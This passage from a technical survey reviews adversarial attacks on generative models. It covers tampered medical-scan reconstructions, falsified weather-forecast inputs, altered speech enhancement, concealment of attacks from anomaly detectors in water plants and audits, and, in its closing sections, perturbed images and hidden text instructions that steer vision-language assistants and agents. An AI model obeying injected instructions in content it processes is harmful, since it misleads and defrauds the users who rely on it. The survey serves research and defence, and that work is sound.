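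The mask $m$ is 1 in the region of the line and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The first term makes the line appear, and the second keeps the rest of the picture as it was. A separate limit keeps the change to every measurement very small.

Buğday and colleagues report that the attack was highly successful on knee and brain scans. The altered inputs were almost identical to the originals, scoring nearly 1 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. The reconstructions of brain scans scored 0.98 with one network, VarNet, as expected from a small local addition. With the other, U-Net, they averaged only 0.68, so the attack probably changed much more of the image than the line. Standard measures of image quality did not reliably detect the false reconstructions. A white line is much easier to draw than a convincing tumour, and Buğday's group suggests inserting real pathologies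 as a further experiment.

This success seems to conflict with Genzel's results, and Buğday and colleagues say that researchers have not reached a consensus. The results may conflict partly because the groups measured different things. A small false detail barely changes the overall error, so a network can look stable by that measure and still be vulnerable to a targeted attack.

Diffusion models are vulnerable too, even to an attacker who has no copy of them. In *On Instabilities of Unsupervised Denoising Diffusion Models in Magnetic Resonance Imaging Reconstruction*, Han, Nebelung and colleagues (2024) designed perturbations on an ordinary network and applied them to a diffusion model. A perturbation 1% as large as the measurements distorted the grey matter in a brain scan. Han and colleagues consider such false structures hard for people to notice, but they base this on example pictures,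 not a test with radiologists. They also did not try to control what the false tissue looked like.

### Who could alter raw scanner data

Most of these researchers were studying instability, not deliberate attacks. Antun's group lists patient movement and faulty equipment as possible causes of harmful perturbations. Genzel and colleagues write that there is typically no adversary in medical imaging, and Darestani and colleagues describe the MRI scanner as a closed system. They used adversarial examples to find out how bad an accidental error could be. A deliberate attacker would need access to the raw measurements and a reason to alter them instead of the finished image.

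*A New Methodology for Information Security Risk Assessment for Medical Devices* (2020) describes how data moves through a CT scanner. The gantry, the part that measures the X-rays, sends raw measurements to a reconstruction computer, either directly or through the technician's control computer, depending on the device. The images then go to the control computer and on to the hospital's archive, where doctors open them.

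*Security of Medical Cyber-physical Systems* (2019) notes that medical scanners connect to their manufacturers' servers for updates and remote control, so someone who broke into such a server could install malicious software on the scanners. Mirsky and colleagues suggest that an attacker could trick a technician into installing a fraudulent update, or visit the hospital disguised as one of the manufacturer's engineers. *Know Your Enemy* (2018), a survey of attacks on imaging devices, rates CT scanners as the most at risk because of their central role in urgent care.

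But an intruder who gets this far can usually edit the finished images directly, as Mirsky's group did, which is much easier. To alter the raw data instead, the intruder has to compute a new perturbation for each patient between the scan and the reconstruction.

An attacker would do better to alter the raw data than the finished image in two situations. First, if hospitals adopt digital signatures and the scanner signs each image after reconstruction, an image edited later will fail the check, while a false reconstruction will carry a valid signature. Second, if investigators reconstruct the image again from stored measurements, they will get the same false lesion, whereas an edited image would not match the new reconstruction. But somebody who controls the reconstruction computer can replace the image before it is signed, so the first advantage matters only to an intruder who can change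 the measurements but not that computer. The experiments on scans are therefore much better evidence about possible accidents than about a likely crime.

### False weather forecasts

The motive is stronger in weather forecasting. A government can't edit another country's forecast, but it may operate a satellite that supplies readings for that forecast. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (Imgrund, Eisenhofer and Rieck, 2025) tested whether altered readings could mislead GenCast, a diffusion model from Google that outperformed the best conventional medium-range system.

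Forecasters first combine readings from satellites, ground stations, balloons, ships and aircraft into one estimate of the weather at every point on a global grid. This step, called data assimilation, weighs the readings against a recent short-range forecast. GenCast takes the estimates for two successive times and generates the next state by turning random noise into a weather map over 40 steps. It then uses that output to predict the following state. Running it several times with different noise gives a range of possible forecasts.

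The attack changes the two starting states so that the forecast for a chosen place, two days later, shows the weather the attacker wants. To raise the wind over London, for instance, the search maximises the lowest predicted wind speed in the area. Backpropagating through every step of GenCast would take too much computation, so Imgrund's group approximates each prediction with two steps, one at a high noise level and one at a low one. They repeat the search 50 times with fresh noise so that the perturbation doesn't depend on one particular noise sample.

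According to the paper's summary, the attack changes less than 0.1% of the measurements, comparable to tampering with one satellite. In the experiments, the attack makes tiny changes to values across the whole globe, and the percentage measures how much noise they add compared with the usual error in the starting data, not how many readings are altered. Around 100 satellites contribute to a major European system, so Imgrund and colleagues estimate that an average one accounts for more than 1% of the observation error. They limited the attack to 0.25% to be cautious.

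They chose 100 of the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and a random time in 2022 for each. They defined an extreme event as a departure from normal beyond the 99th percentile. On average, the attack needed a noise level of about 0.08% to produce a forecast of extreme wind or heat, and less than 0.05% for extreme rain. At the 0.25% limit, it raised the forecast wind by 111 km/h, the temperature by 24.6°C and the rainfall over 12 hours by 221 mm. A forecaster would probably question a sudden rise of 24.6°C, but an attacker could aim for a smaller change.

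Hiding a real event may do more harm than inventing one. Imgrund and colleagues tried this on three past disasters, altering the data two and a half days before the peak:

- **Cyclone Amphan, 2020:** the forecast rain disappeared from the target region. In the false forecast, the storm released its rain over the ocean and weakened before reaching land, which looked plausible.
- **The European heat wave of 2006:** the extreme heat disappeared, even outside the target region. But the attack overshot and predicted only 5–10°C around the North Sea, which would look odd in a heat wave.
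- **Hurricane Katrina, 2005:** the predicted path moved away from New Orleans to a landfall that the researchers had chosen.

The motives they name include economic harm from altered regional wind forecasts, social disruption from false alarms, and physical harm from missing warnings. They think the attack is beyond the ability of typical cybercriminals but suits a state, which might manipulate its own satellite's data to harm another country. These motives fit the attack well because the attacker controls part of the input, has no access to the output, and needs the victim to trust that output for only a day or two.

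The experiment skips a difficult part of the attack by changing the finished grid directly. The operator of one satellite controls only some of the readings that go into that grid. Data assimilation would mix the false readings with many genuine ones, and the experiment doesn't show that the designed pattern would survive. Forecasters also update their predictions continually, so the attacker would have to keep up the deception until people acted on it. Imgrund and colleagues respond that their noise limit is conservative and that future systems may take in raw observations directly, which would let an attacker design false readings without the intermediate grid.

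The attacker also needs a copy of the model, which is realistic for now because developers of leading weather models generally publish them. Without a copy, an attacker who needed 1,000 test forecasts from a system that produced one every 12 hours would have to wait about 500 days.

To see whether forecasters could detect the attack, Imgrund's group used a statistical test for excess noise in the data. Even if forecasters knew the normal noise level exactly, the test would catch only about 3% of attacks on wind and temperature and 0.2% of those on rain. The group concludes that statistical detection is not a viable defence, which is too strong a conclusion from a test of total noise. The perturbations also have a pattern, and a detector for that pattern might do better.

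Forecasters could compare an AI forecast with a conventional one, which simulates the physics of the atmosphere. *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) describes adversarial perturbations as exploiting artefacts of the model rather than making physically plausible changes to the weather. If that is right, a physical simulation given the same altered data would probably not predict the same false storm. Imgrund and colleagues object that forecasters who run this check only when the AI model predicts something extreme will miss an attack that hides a disaster. A disagreement between the forecasts also doesn't prove an attack, because the AI model sometimes predicts extreme weather earlier and more accurately. But a centre that always runs both systems would see when they disagree about a hurricane, and could investigate before cancelling an evacuation.

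### Changing the words in cleaned-up speech

Speech enhancement removes background noise from a voice, for example in a hearing aid or on a phone call. Older methods could do little more than turn down the noisy parts of the sound. Newer models can rebuild the speech, so they might also rebuild it as something else. Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann (2025) tested this in *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?*

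They took 100 pairs of recordings, each with a noisy sentence and a clean, unrelated sentence that the attacker wanted the listener to hear. They had full knowledge of the enhancement model and searched for added sound that would make the model turn the first sentence into the second. A loud sound makes nearby quieter sounds hard to hear, so they used a model of human hearing to hide the added sound under the original recording. They also limited the added sound's total energy.

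Three types of model shared the same basic network. The first maps noisy speech directly to clean speech, the second calculates how much to change each part of the sound, and the third is a diffusion model. Speech-recognition software then transcribed the output, and Makarov and colleagues counted the errors relative to the attacker's sentence:

| Type of model | Word error rate with hidden perturbation | Strength of perturbation relative to recording |
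|---|---|---|
| Direct mapping | 20% | 0.23 |
| Adjusting each part of the sound | 23% | 0.23 |
| Diffusion | 80% | 0.40 |

The direct model thus output most of the attacker's words. Without limits on the perturbation, its error rate fell to 2%, but the added sound was louder than the original recording. The limited perturbation was also somewhat audible. The altered recordings averaged 3.2 on a scale from 1 to nearly 5 that rates their quality against the unaltered ones. But listeners expect some noise in a recording that needs cleaning, so the extra noise might not seem suspicious.

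The diffusion model resisted much better, with the attack's error rate at 47% even when the perturbation had no limits. Makarov and colleagues attribute part of this to the fresh random noise that the model uses at each step. When they fixed that noise in advance, the unlimited attack's error rate fell to 27%. Using more steps also helped the defence, raising the attack's error rate from 22% with 15 steps to 57% with 35.

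A person who hears different words from everyone else in the room could be misled about an instruction or an agreement, and would have little reason to blame the hearing aid. But the attack computes its perturbation from the complete recording and adds it digitally. In a live conversation, the attacker would have to predict the speaker's words and play the right sound at the right moment. A recorded message is a more realistic target, if the attacker can alter it before the listener's device cleans it. An attacker who could send the listener a different recording would not need this method, so it makes most sense when other people will hear the original and confirm that it sounds normal.

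### Generative models that clean a classifier's input

As with compressed pictures, a reconstruction can look right to a person and still mislead a classifier, such as a program that detects tumours. Genzel and colleagues showed this by reconstructing handwritten digits from 300 measurements each and running a classifier on the results. As they increased the perturbation, the classifier's accuracy fell from almost perfect to zero, although their example, a 9, still looked like a 9. This happened with both the classical and the neural reconstruction methods. A stable reconstruction is therefore not enough to protect a program that makes a decision from it.

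Some developers deliberately put a generative model in front of a classifier to remove adversarial perturbations. The idea is that the model knows what ordinary pictures look like, so it should keep the object and discard the attacker's changes. Defense-GAN, proposed in 2018, uses the generator $g$ of a GAN. It searches for the code whose picture comes closest to the input,

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|g(z) - x\|_2^2$$

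and gives the classifier $g(z^*)$ in place of $x$. If the generator can't draw the perturbation, the perturbation disappears. But the generator must also be able to draw the object, which is hard for varied photographs.

DiffPure, from 2022, uses a diffusion model instead. It first mixes the input with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\epsilon$$

and then runs the diffusion model backwards to remove it. With $\alpha = 0.96$, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.2 per pixel, far more than a typical perturbation of 0.03. One might expect this to drown the perturbation completely. But designed changes add up where random ones largely cancel, as they do in a VAE's encoder, so part of the attacker's signal can survive.

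The cleaner also becomes a target, because the classifier receives only the cleaned picture. The attacker can treat the two models as one network and search for an input that the classifier mislabels after cleaning. The motive is the same as for any attack on a classifier, but the attacker must also get past the generative model.

Tests that ignore the cleaner can make it look almost perfect. In *Human Aligned Compression for Robust Models*, Räber, Plesner and colleagues (2025) used image codecs as cleaners, including HiFiC, the codec that changed the digits of a photographed number. These are the accuracies of one classifier on an easy set of ten categories, with changes of up to 0.03 per pixel:

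| Cleaner | No attack | Attack ignores the cleaner | Attack takes the cleaner into account |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4% | – |
| JPEG | 100% | 98% | 21% |
| ELIC (learned) | 98% | 98% | 28% |
| HiFiC (learned) | 98% | 96% | 20% |

Räber and colleagues still consider the learned codecs a useful defence because they are fast and give some protection even against an informed attacker. Compressing and decompressing a picture several times increased that protection. But the attack took only ten steps, and more steps might lower the accuracy further.

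DiffPure is harder to evaluate, because an attacker must work backwards through dozens of random steps, which takes a lot of memory. Its developers used a mathematical shortcut and reported that 70.64% of small test photographs still received the right label under attack. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) questioned this result because the shortcut depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. *DiffAttack* (2023) reduced the figure to 46.88% with a stronger method. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computed exact gradients and obtained 55.96%. In the same study, another diffusion cleaner, GDMP, fell from a claimed 90.10% to 40.97%.

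The lowest figure for DiffPure, 46.88%, is the best guide to how well it protects a classifier. Even at that figure, DiffPure does far better than an undefended classifier, which usually gets almost everything wrong under such an attack. *ADBM* (2024) argues that even the later tests were too weak, because they used too few search steps or averaged over too few random draws. The same doubt applies to the diffusion model that resisted Makarov's attack on speech. Its randomness may really protect it, or may only have made a 150-step search less effective.

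Developers have also tried diffusion cleaning on sound. *Defending against Adversarial Audio via Diffusion Model* (2023) introduced AudioPure, which cleans recordings before software recognises spoken commands. Its tests did use exact gradients, and accuracy under attack was up to 20 percentage points higher with AudioPure than with a recogniser trained on adversarial examples. A later attack targets speech tokenizers, which turn recordings into the tokens that language models process. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) reports that two speech-recognition systems still had word error rates of 97% and 43% after an enhancement model cleaned the altered recordings. The enhancement model could suppress the audible disturbance but not reliably restore the original tokens. The attack also outperformed earlier ones against AudioPure and other defences.

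## Exploiting what a model has learned to treat as normal

Generative models can clean a classifier's input because they have learned what ordinary data look like. Engineers also use these models to detect anomalies. A model trained only on the normal behaviour of a water plant or a computer network can raise an alarm when new data do not fit. Somebody tampering with the plant therefore has a reason to fool the model, to avoid being caught.

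Some systems raise an alarm based on how closely a generative model's output matches its input. An attacker manipulates the output to influence the alarm, even though nobody looks at the output.

### Reconstruction error as an alarm

An autoencoder trained on normal data usually reproduces similar data well and unusual data badly. A detector can therefore compare $n$ sensor readings $x_i$ with their reconstructions $\hat{x}_i$ and raise an alarm if

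$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \hat{x}_i)^2 > \theta$$

The operator sets the threshold $\theta$ so that normal data rarely exceed it. Training requires no examples of attacks, which are hard to collect without damaging the plant.

Suppose two meters on the same pipe normally show the same flow. An autoencoder compresses their readings to the average and reconstructs both readings as that average. A thief draws off water between the meters, so they read 0.8 and 0.4. Both reconstructions are 0.6, which gives an error of $0.2^2 = 0.04$. If the threshold is 0.01, the alarm goes off.

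Now suppose the thief can change the second meter's reading. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.62 brings the average to 0.71 and the error down to $0.09^2 = 0.0081$, which is too low to trigger the alarm even though the meters still disagree. Replaying an old reading could backfire. If both meters read 0.3 at the same time yesterday and the thief replays that value on the second meter alone, the error rises to $0.25^2 = 0.0625$, which is higher than if the thief had changed nothing.

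### Hiding an attack on a water system

*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) tested such attacks on two water distribution systems. The Stuxnet malware is a real precedent for the motive, since it slowed down nuclear centrifuges and faked the sensor readings that would have revealed the slowdown.

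One system was a simulated network with 43 sensors, and the other was a test plant in Singapore with 82. The detector's threshold was the error that only 0.5% of its training data exceeded, and the detector averaged the error over a short period to avoid false alarms. The attacker had already disturbed the physical process and wanted to hide the disturbance by changing readings on their way to the control room.

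Erba and colleagues compared three methods. A replay attack sends old readings from a normal period. An attacker with full knowledge of the detector can find the reading with the largest error, adjust it within its normal range, and repeat until the total error falls below the threshold. An attacker without that knowledge can record normal traffic and train an autoencoder on it to turn the true readings into more ordinary ones, which the attacker sends in their place.

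The table gives the share of the attack period that the detector flagged. In the last three rows, the attacker could change only the sensors connected to one controller.

| Concealment | Simulated network | Test plant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 68% |
| Replay, all sensors | 0% | 7% |
| Search, all sensors | 14% | 7% |
| Attacker's autoencoder, all sensors | 14% | 31% |
| Replay, one controller | 36% | 64% |
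| Search, one controller | 34% | 12% |
| Attacker's autoencoder, one controller | 34% | 36% |

An attacker who controls every sensor can replay old data, which works at least as well as an adversarial example and takes no computation. Adversarial examples are useful when the attacker controls only some sensors. In the simulated network, replaying data on fewer than 40 of the 43 sensors usually raised more alarms than not concealing the attack at all, for the same reason as in the two-meter example. In the test plant, an attacker who knew the detector could cut detection from 68% to 12% by changing the readings of only 4 of the 82 sensors.

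The autoencoder method was also fast enough for live use, taking about 5 milliseconds per set of readings. Erba and colleagues ran five physical manipulations on the test plant and simulated the changes to the sensor values. The detector caught four of the manipulations without concealment and none with it.

This is strong evidence for the motive because the attacker controls part of the input, can't access the alarm itself, and gains time to do damage. The attacker does need access to the plant's network, which is plausible because many industrial devices are decades old and don't authenticate their messages. Erba and colleagues acknowledge that authenticating every sensor signal would eventually prevent the attack on the plant's network, though it would somewhat impair normal operation.

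### Accounting entries designed to escape an audit

Auditors also use software to search a company's journal entries, the records of individual transactions, for anomalies such as suspicious amounts and rarely used accounts. Some of this software uses fixed rules, some uses statistics, and some newer tools use autoencoders.

*Adversarial Learning of Deepfakes in Accounting* (Schreyer, Reimer and colleagues, 2019) proposed that an employee could train a generative model on the company's records and use it to produce entries that hide a fraud. As in CT-GAN, the attacker owns the generative model, and the target here is the audit software. The entries are adversarial examples in the broad sense, although the fraudster generates them from scratch.

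Schreyer and colleagues used 307,457 lines of real entries from one company's financial year and 533,009 lines of synthetic data. Their autoencoder reduced each entry to a two-number code and grouped the codes into clusters, which turned out to match processes such as automated payments and supplier invoices. A discriminator trained alongside it scored how ordinary each code was. A fraudster could move through a cluster to change an entry's amount while keeping its score high.

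They give two examples. In one, an invoice for \$47,632.45 exceeds the company's approval limit of \$25,000, so the fraudster replaces it with five smaller invoices that add up to the same total. In the other, a single payment of \$8,920 stands out because it went to a rarely used account. The fraudster adds 15 similar payments so that the account no longer looks unusual.

Neither example is a strong reason to use a neural network. The five invoices are 5%, 10%, 20%, 25% and 40% of the original amount, which a bookkeeper could work out with a calculator. The extra payments create a new problem, because each time about \$8,000 would have to leave a bank account or remain unexplained.

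Schreyer and colleagues also did not run the entries through any audit software. Only the fraudster's own discriminator scored them, and the differences were small. In the synthetic data, entries from the recommended region scored between 0.49 and 0.54, while the unusual ones scored between 0.38 and 0.46. The motive makes sense because fraudsters already adapt to audit tools, but the experiment shows only that a model can generate plausible entries.

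### Different inputs with the same reconstruction

In the usual attack, two inputs look alike but have different reconstructions. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Type I Attack for Generative Models*, reversed this. They changed an image until it was meaningless while its reconstruction stayed much the same. In effect, they searched for an image $x'$ that minimises

$$\|G(x') - x\| - \lambda\|x' - x\|$$

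where $x$ is the original image and $G$ encodes and decodes. The first term keeps the reconstruction close to the original, and the second rewards changes to the input.

The name comes from statistics, where a Type I error is detecting something that isn't there and a Type II error is missing something that is. *Adversarial Attack Type I* (2018) had applied the distinction to classifiers. For an autoencoder, a slightly altered 1 that comes out as a 0 is a Type II case, while a patch of noise that comes out as a clean 1 is a Type I case.

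Such inputs exist because a code leaves out some information about the input. In the two-meter example, readings of 0.8 and 0.4 have the same reconstruction as readings of 1.0 and 0.2, because the code keeps only the average. Sun and colleagues argue that their attack exploits features the model should use but doesn't, so it isn't stopped by defences against the usual attack, which exploits features the model should ignore.

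For handwritten digits, the altered inputs differed from the originals by 0.61 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, but the reconstructions differed by only 0.06. For faces, the inputs differed by 0.31 and the reconstructions by 0.03, and two face-recognition programs classified the reconstructions as the same person.

It is harder to see who would gain. Sun and colleagues say only that such inputs could harm the transmission of compressed information. A sender could disguise a forbidden picture as noise that the receiver's decoder turns back into the picture, but encrypting the file would be simpler. An intruder might want to be missing from compressed surveillance footage, but would need a physical version of the attack. The most convincing use is the signer's denial that Madden's group described, but it requires identical compressed files, which are much harder to produce than similar reconstructions.

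The attack would also set off a reconstruction-error alarm in many cases. If an input is far from the original and its reconstruction is close to the original, then the input must be far from its own reconstruction. For the digits, the reported averages imply an error of at least

$$0.61 - 0.06 - 0.10 = 0.45$$

per pixel, where 0.10 is the model's error on ordinary digits. An alarm set anywhere near that ordinary level would go off. Sun and colleagues also tried a version that searches among codes and decodes the result to get the altered input. It changed the digits by only 0.21, with reconstructions that differed by nearly 0.10, so this calculation no longer guarantees a large error. The attacker can avoid the alarm more easily by changing the input less, but then the attack also achieves less.

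### Making a generator produce foreign images

A plain GAN starts from random numbers, and some services let the user's device supply them. *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models* (Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi, 2019) showed that a user can choose these numbers so that the generator produces a picture of something it was never trained to draw. For example, a generator trained on celebrity faces produced a handwritten digit.

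They assumed that the service's owner checks whether the numbers look random before running the generator. For a target picture $x_t$ and a generator $g$, the attack searches for a list of numbers $z$ that minimises

$$d\big(x_t, g(z)\big) + \sum_{i=1}^{k}\omega_i\,\big(m_i(z) - \mu_i\big)^2$$

The first term is the distance between the generated picture and the target. In the second term, $m_i(z)$ is the average of the $i$-th powers of the numbers in $z$, $\mu_i$ is the value expected for genuine random numbers, and $\omega_i$ is a weight. For a standard normal distribution, the first four expected values are 0, 1, 0 and 3.

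Pasquini and colleagues tried to make generators reproduce 128 small pictures of faces, shoes, written characters and everyday objects. At least 99% of the lists of numbers they used as input passed a standard statistical test for randomness. For a generator trained on varied photographs of animals and vehicles, the typical error per pixel was about 0.10 with 100 input numbers and 0.06 with 512. The attack failed on a generator trained only on digits with coloured backgrounds, probably because the range of images it could produce was too narrow. The attack still worked, though less accurately, on generators that produce images in a category chosen by the owner.

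The owner's test is weak because it checks the values in the list but not their order. Shuffling a list of 100 random numbers leaves the test result unchanged but produces a completely different picture, so an attacker can search an enormous number of lists that pass the test.

A malicious user could make an offensive picture by other means, but an attack gives them one that the owner's model really did generate, perhaps stored in the service's public gallery. Pasquini and colleagues describe this as defacement and compare it to cross-site scripting, in which an attacker plants content in someone else's web page. They note that the attacker may well have a copy of the generator, because many services use public models or run the model in the user's browser.

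Some blame could plausibly fall on the owner, at least at first, because they can't dismiss the picture as a fake and the input passes their own test. But they could show that the user supplied the input, and that the chance of getting such a picture from random numbers is negligible. The attack also works only on a service that accepts raw numbers, not on one that takes a text prompt and draws the random numbers on its own server. A forged watermark is more useful for discrediting a company, because it works on any photograph and stays with the picture wherever it is shared.

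The pictures in the main experiments were also only 32 pixels wide. Pasquini and colleagues found one type of generator that resisted the attack, and they acknowledge that an owner could check the generated picture as well as the input. Checking the output would be the natural defence, since an offensive picture must be recognisable to offend anyone.

### Likelihood as an alarm

Some generative models can calculate an input's likelihood, which measures how probable the input is under the model. A simple filter could therefore reject any input with a low likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* that this filter can fail even without an attacker.

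The researchers trained models on photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested them on pictures of house numbers. Three types of model, including a VAE, gave the house numbers a higher likelihood than the kind of picture they had been trained on. With one model, Glow, encoding new photographs of animals and vehicles took an average of 3.46 bits per pixel value, while encoding house numbers took only 2.39. Fewer bits mean a higher likelihood, and because each picture has 3,072 values, the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per picture. Averaging five separately trained models made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not give photographs of animals and vehicles a higher likelihood.

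A simple model shows how this can happen. Suppose ordinary data consist of 100 numbers from a standard normal distribution. Apart from a constant, the log-likelihood of an input is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{100} x_i^2$$

The squares of a typical input's values add up to about 100, so it scores $-50$. A list of 100 zeros scores 0, the highest possible value, although the distribution would practically never produce it. Data with the same average as the training data but less variation therefore looks more likely than the training data. Nalisnick and colleagues found that images of house numbers have the same average as the photographs but vary less. Single-colour images had the highest likelihood of all, and moving an image's colours towards grey raised its likelihood.

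An attacker may therefore get past such an alarm just by reducing the contrast, without running a search or having a copy of the model. The defender could also reject inputs whose likelihood is too high, which would catch plain images and many of the house numbers, but the attacker could then adjust the contrast until the likelihood was typical. Nalisnick and colleagues don't rule out using generative models to detect foreign data, and they point to other work that succeeded with different measures or by showing the model unusual examples during training.

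### Combining several signals

Defenders can combine several signals so that an input that passes one check fails another. But Bunzel and Siwakoti (2026) write in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* that most current systems of this kind compare a single score with a fixed threshold.

Bunzel and Siwakoti studied an attack that gets malicious network traffic past an autoencoder by changing only the time between packets. They added a detector that measures how much of the reconstruction error falls on the timing data. It caught 99.7% of the altered traffic, with two false alarms in about 39,000 samples. Another detector, a small autoencoder trained on timing alone, caught 98.6%. But they designed both detectors knowing what the attack changes, and assumed the attacker didn't know about the detectors. The first detector also caught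 only about a quarter of two kinds of attack on a smart light bulb.

When Bunzel and Siwakoti saved the altered traffic as ordinary packet files, rounding the times to whole microseconds undid much of the perturbation, and the original detector's error returned almost to its earlier value.

In an experiment on company accounts, an extra fraud signal helped mainly while the attacker didn't know about it. Raff, Benaroch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Financial Reporting via Maximum Violated Multi-Objective Attack*, considered a struggling company that wants to report higher earnings while lowering its score on a common fraud test. The test is a weighted sum of financial ratios, not a generative model. They used yearly reports from 402 companies with confirmed fraud, allowed changes of up to 20% per item, and required the books to balance. The attack achieved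 both goals in 66% of cases. When they added a third goal, lowering a second fraud score, the attack met all three in 37% of cases without considering that score and in 62% when it took the score into account.

Using different types of detector doesn't reliably solve the problem either. In the water systems, readings from the attacker's autoencoder also got past two detectors with other network designs. By contrast, *Assessing the Resilience of Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems to Adversarial Manipulation* (2025) reports that attacks designed on autoencoders worked poorly against detectors that predict a car's next message, and sometimes made detection easier. This may be because the water attack imitates normal data in general, while an attack designed around one detector's errors may trigger another.

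Data that the attacker cannot change offer better protection. Zeng, Bi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FraudBench* on classifiers for fraud and loan risk. In the loan data, checking for valid records looked effective only when the attack ignored the rules that such records must follow, in which case an average of 3.7 attacks succeeded after invalid records were discarded. When the attack followed the main rules from the start and changed only the fields a borrower controls, 2,832 succeeded. In a set of online payments, however, restricting the attacker to the fields they could realistically change stopped most of the attacks. A bank that relies on its own records of a customer is therefore harder to fool than one that relies on what the customer reports, whatever model it uses.

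## Using third-party content to change what AI systems tell their users

An AI assistant that summarises web pages or describes pictures depends almost entirely on material that strangers can change. An attacker can change it so that the answer serves them, for example by recommending their product or sending the user to their website. The attacker has no access to the model or the conversation. The user is honest, relies on the answer, and has usually supplied the material. In the more familiar kind of attack, users themselves try to get output that the model's developer has forbidden, so nobody deceives them.

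### Altered images and sounds

Vision-language models take images and text as input and reply in text. In *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, Schlarmann and Hein (2023) asked whether third parties could use images to harm honest users of such a model. They attacked OpenFlamingo, an open model with nine billion parameters, and assumed the attacker had a full copy of it.

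The model writes a caption one token at a time. The probability of a caption $y$ for a picture $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its $L$ tokens, each of which depends on the tokens before it:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{l=1}^{L} p(y_l \mid y_{<l},\, x)$$

The attack searches for a perturbation that makes the model as likely as possible to produce a caption the attacker has chosen, without changing any pixel by more than a fixed limit. Long captions are harder because every token must be correct. If each token has a 90% chance of being correct, a five-token caption appears 59% of the time and a ten-token caption only 35%.

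Schlarmann and Hein allowed changes of 1 or 4 brightness levels out of 255, which are hardly visible. After 500 search steps, the output contained the exact caption for these shares of the pictures:

| Chosen caption | Changes up to 1/255 | Changes up to 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| "Please reset your password" | 52% | 100% |
| "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination" | 4% | 84% |

More computation made the attack succeed more often. In a test on 100 pictures with the smaller limit, 500 steps produced the chosen caption in 56% of cases and 5,000 steps in 83%. Ten steps never produced it but cut the captions' quality score by about half, so spoiling the output is much easier than choosing it, as with compressed pictures.

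A limit of 1/255 is about 0.004 per pixel, roughly a twenty-fifth of what Liang's group needed to replace one photograph with another. Much of the difference is probably due to the type of output. Each token comes from a fixed list, like a classifier's label, and the attacker only has to get a few tokens right.

Schlarmann and Hein name false information, links to malicious websites and fraud as possible harms. They argue that users who have found a model reliable may believe a false caption. Their experiments measured what the model wrote but did not test whether people believed it. A photograph of horses with the caption "Please reset your password" would puzzle most people, but a false caption on a news picture would be easier to believe.

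*Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs* (Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) describes attempts to steer whole conversations with LLaVA and PandaGPT, two open chatbots. The researchers first tried a latent attack, which aims to match a picture's code to the code of a written instruction. It failed because separate networks encode pictures and text, and no picture gave a code close enough to a sentence's. A perfect match would also have erased the picture's own content, so the chatbot could not have answered questions about it. They then searched for perturbations that make the chatbot reply with the wanted words, much as Schlarmann and Hein did.

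In the simpler version of the attack, the chatbot's first reply is a message the attacker wrote. For example, an altered sound clip made PandaGPT output a phishing message. In the other version, the first reply contains an instruction, such as to talk like a pirate. Chatbots use their earlier replies as context for later ones, so the chatbot keeps following the instruction while still answering questions about the picture. This version has a weakness, because the user sees the instruction in the first reply.

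Bagdasaryan and colleagues called their examples proofs of concept, gave no success rates and set no limit on the size of the perturbations. Schlarmann and Hein objected that honest users would notice such large changes, but in several cases the change covered only an unimportant part of the picture and looked like a processing fault. The more lasting point is that even a chatbot with no internet access is exposed, because its user may give it a photo from a job application, a picture from a marketing email or a voice message.

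Today's assistants surpassed the models in these two papers long ago, but newer work still finds the weakness in open models. *CaptionFool* (2026) reports success rates of 94% to 96% on recent captioning models after changing 7 of the 577 patches that the models divide a picture into. The same change works on any picture, so the attacker only has to compute it once. Captioning software describes pictures to people with impaired sight, who may be unable to check the caption against the picture. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) tests training LLaVA's vision encoder on adversarial examples as a possible defence. Work on sound has moved on to hidden audio instructions for AI agents, the subject of *Piggybacking on Perception* (2026).

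This is weaker evidence about the leading commercial assistants. Their developers keep the parameters secret, so an attacker would have to design the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the assistant. The classifier experiments by Sabour's group suggest that a perturbation transferred this way is more likely to cause an error than to produce the result the attacker chose.

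### Instructions hidden in text

An attacker can also steer an assistant with ordinary text, without knowing its parameters. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in a web page, email or document, and the assistant follows them when it processes that material for its user.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C traced the problem to how language models work. A recruiter's software might tell a model to score a CV and then supply the CV. The model receives both as one stretch of text and predicts the next token from all of it. Nothing in the model firmly separates the recruiter's instruction from the applicant's text, so the model may follow a hidden instruction in the CV to approve the applicant.

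Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection, in which text a visitor typed into a form could run as a command. Developers can prevent it reliably by passing commands and data separately. They can't do this with a language model, and David C thinks prompt injection may never be preventable in the same way. Training a model to put its user's instructions first, or marking outside material as data, only makes an attack less likely to succeed.

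*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) classifies indirect injection as a black-box attack because the attacker only needs to place content where an agent will find it. The survey cites tests in which these attacks succeeded more than 60% of the time across leading models, and 50% to 80% of the time against commercial coding agents.

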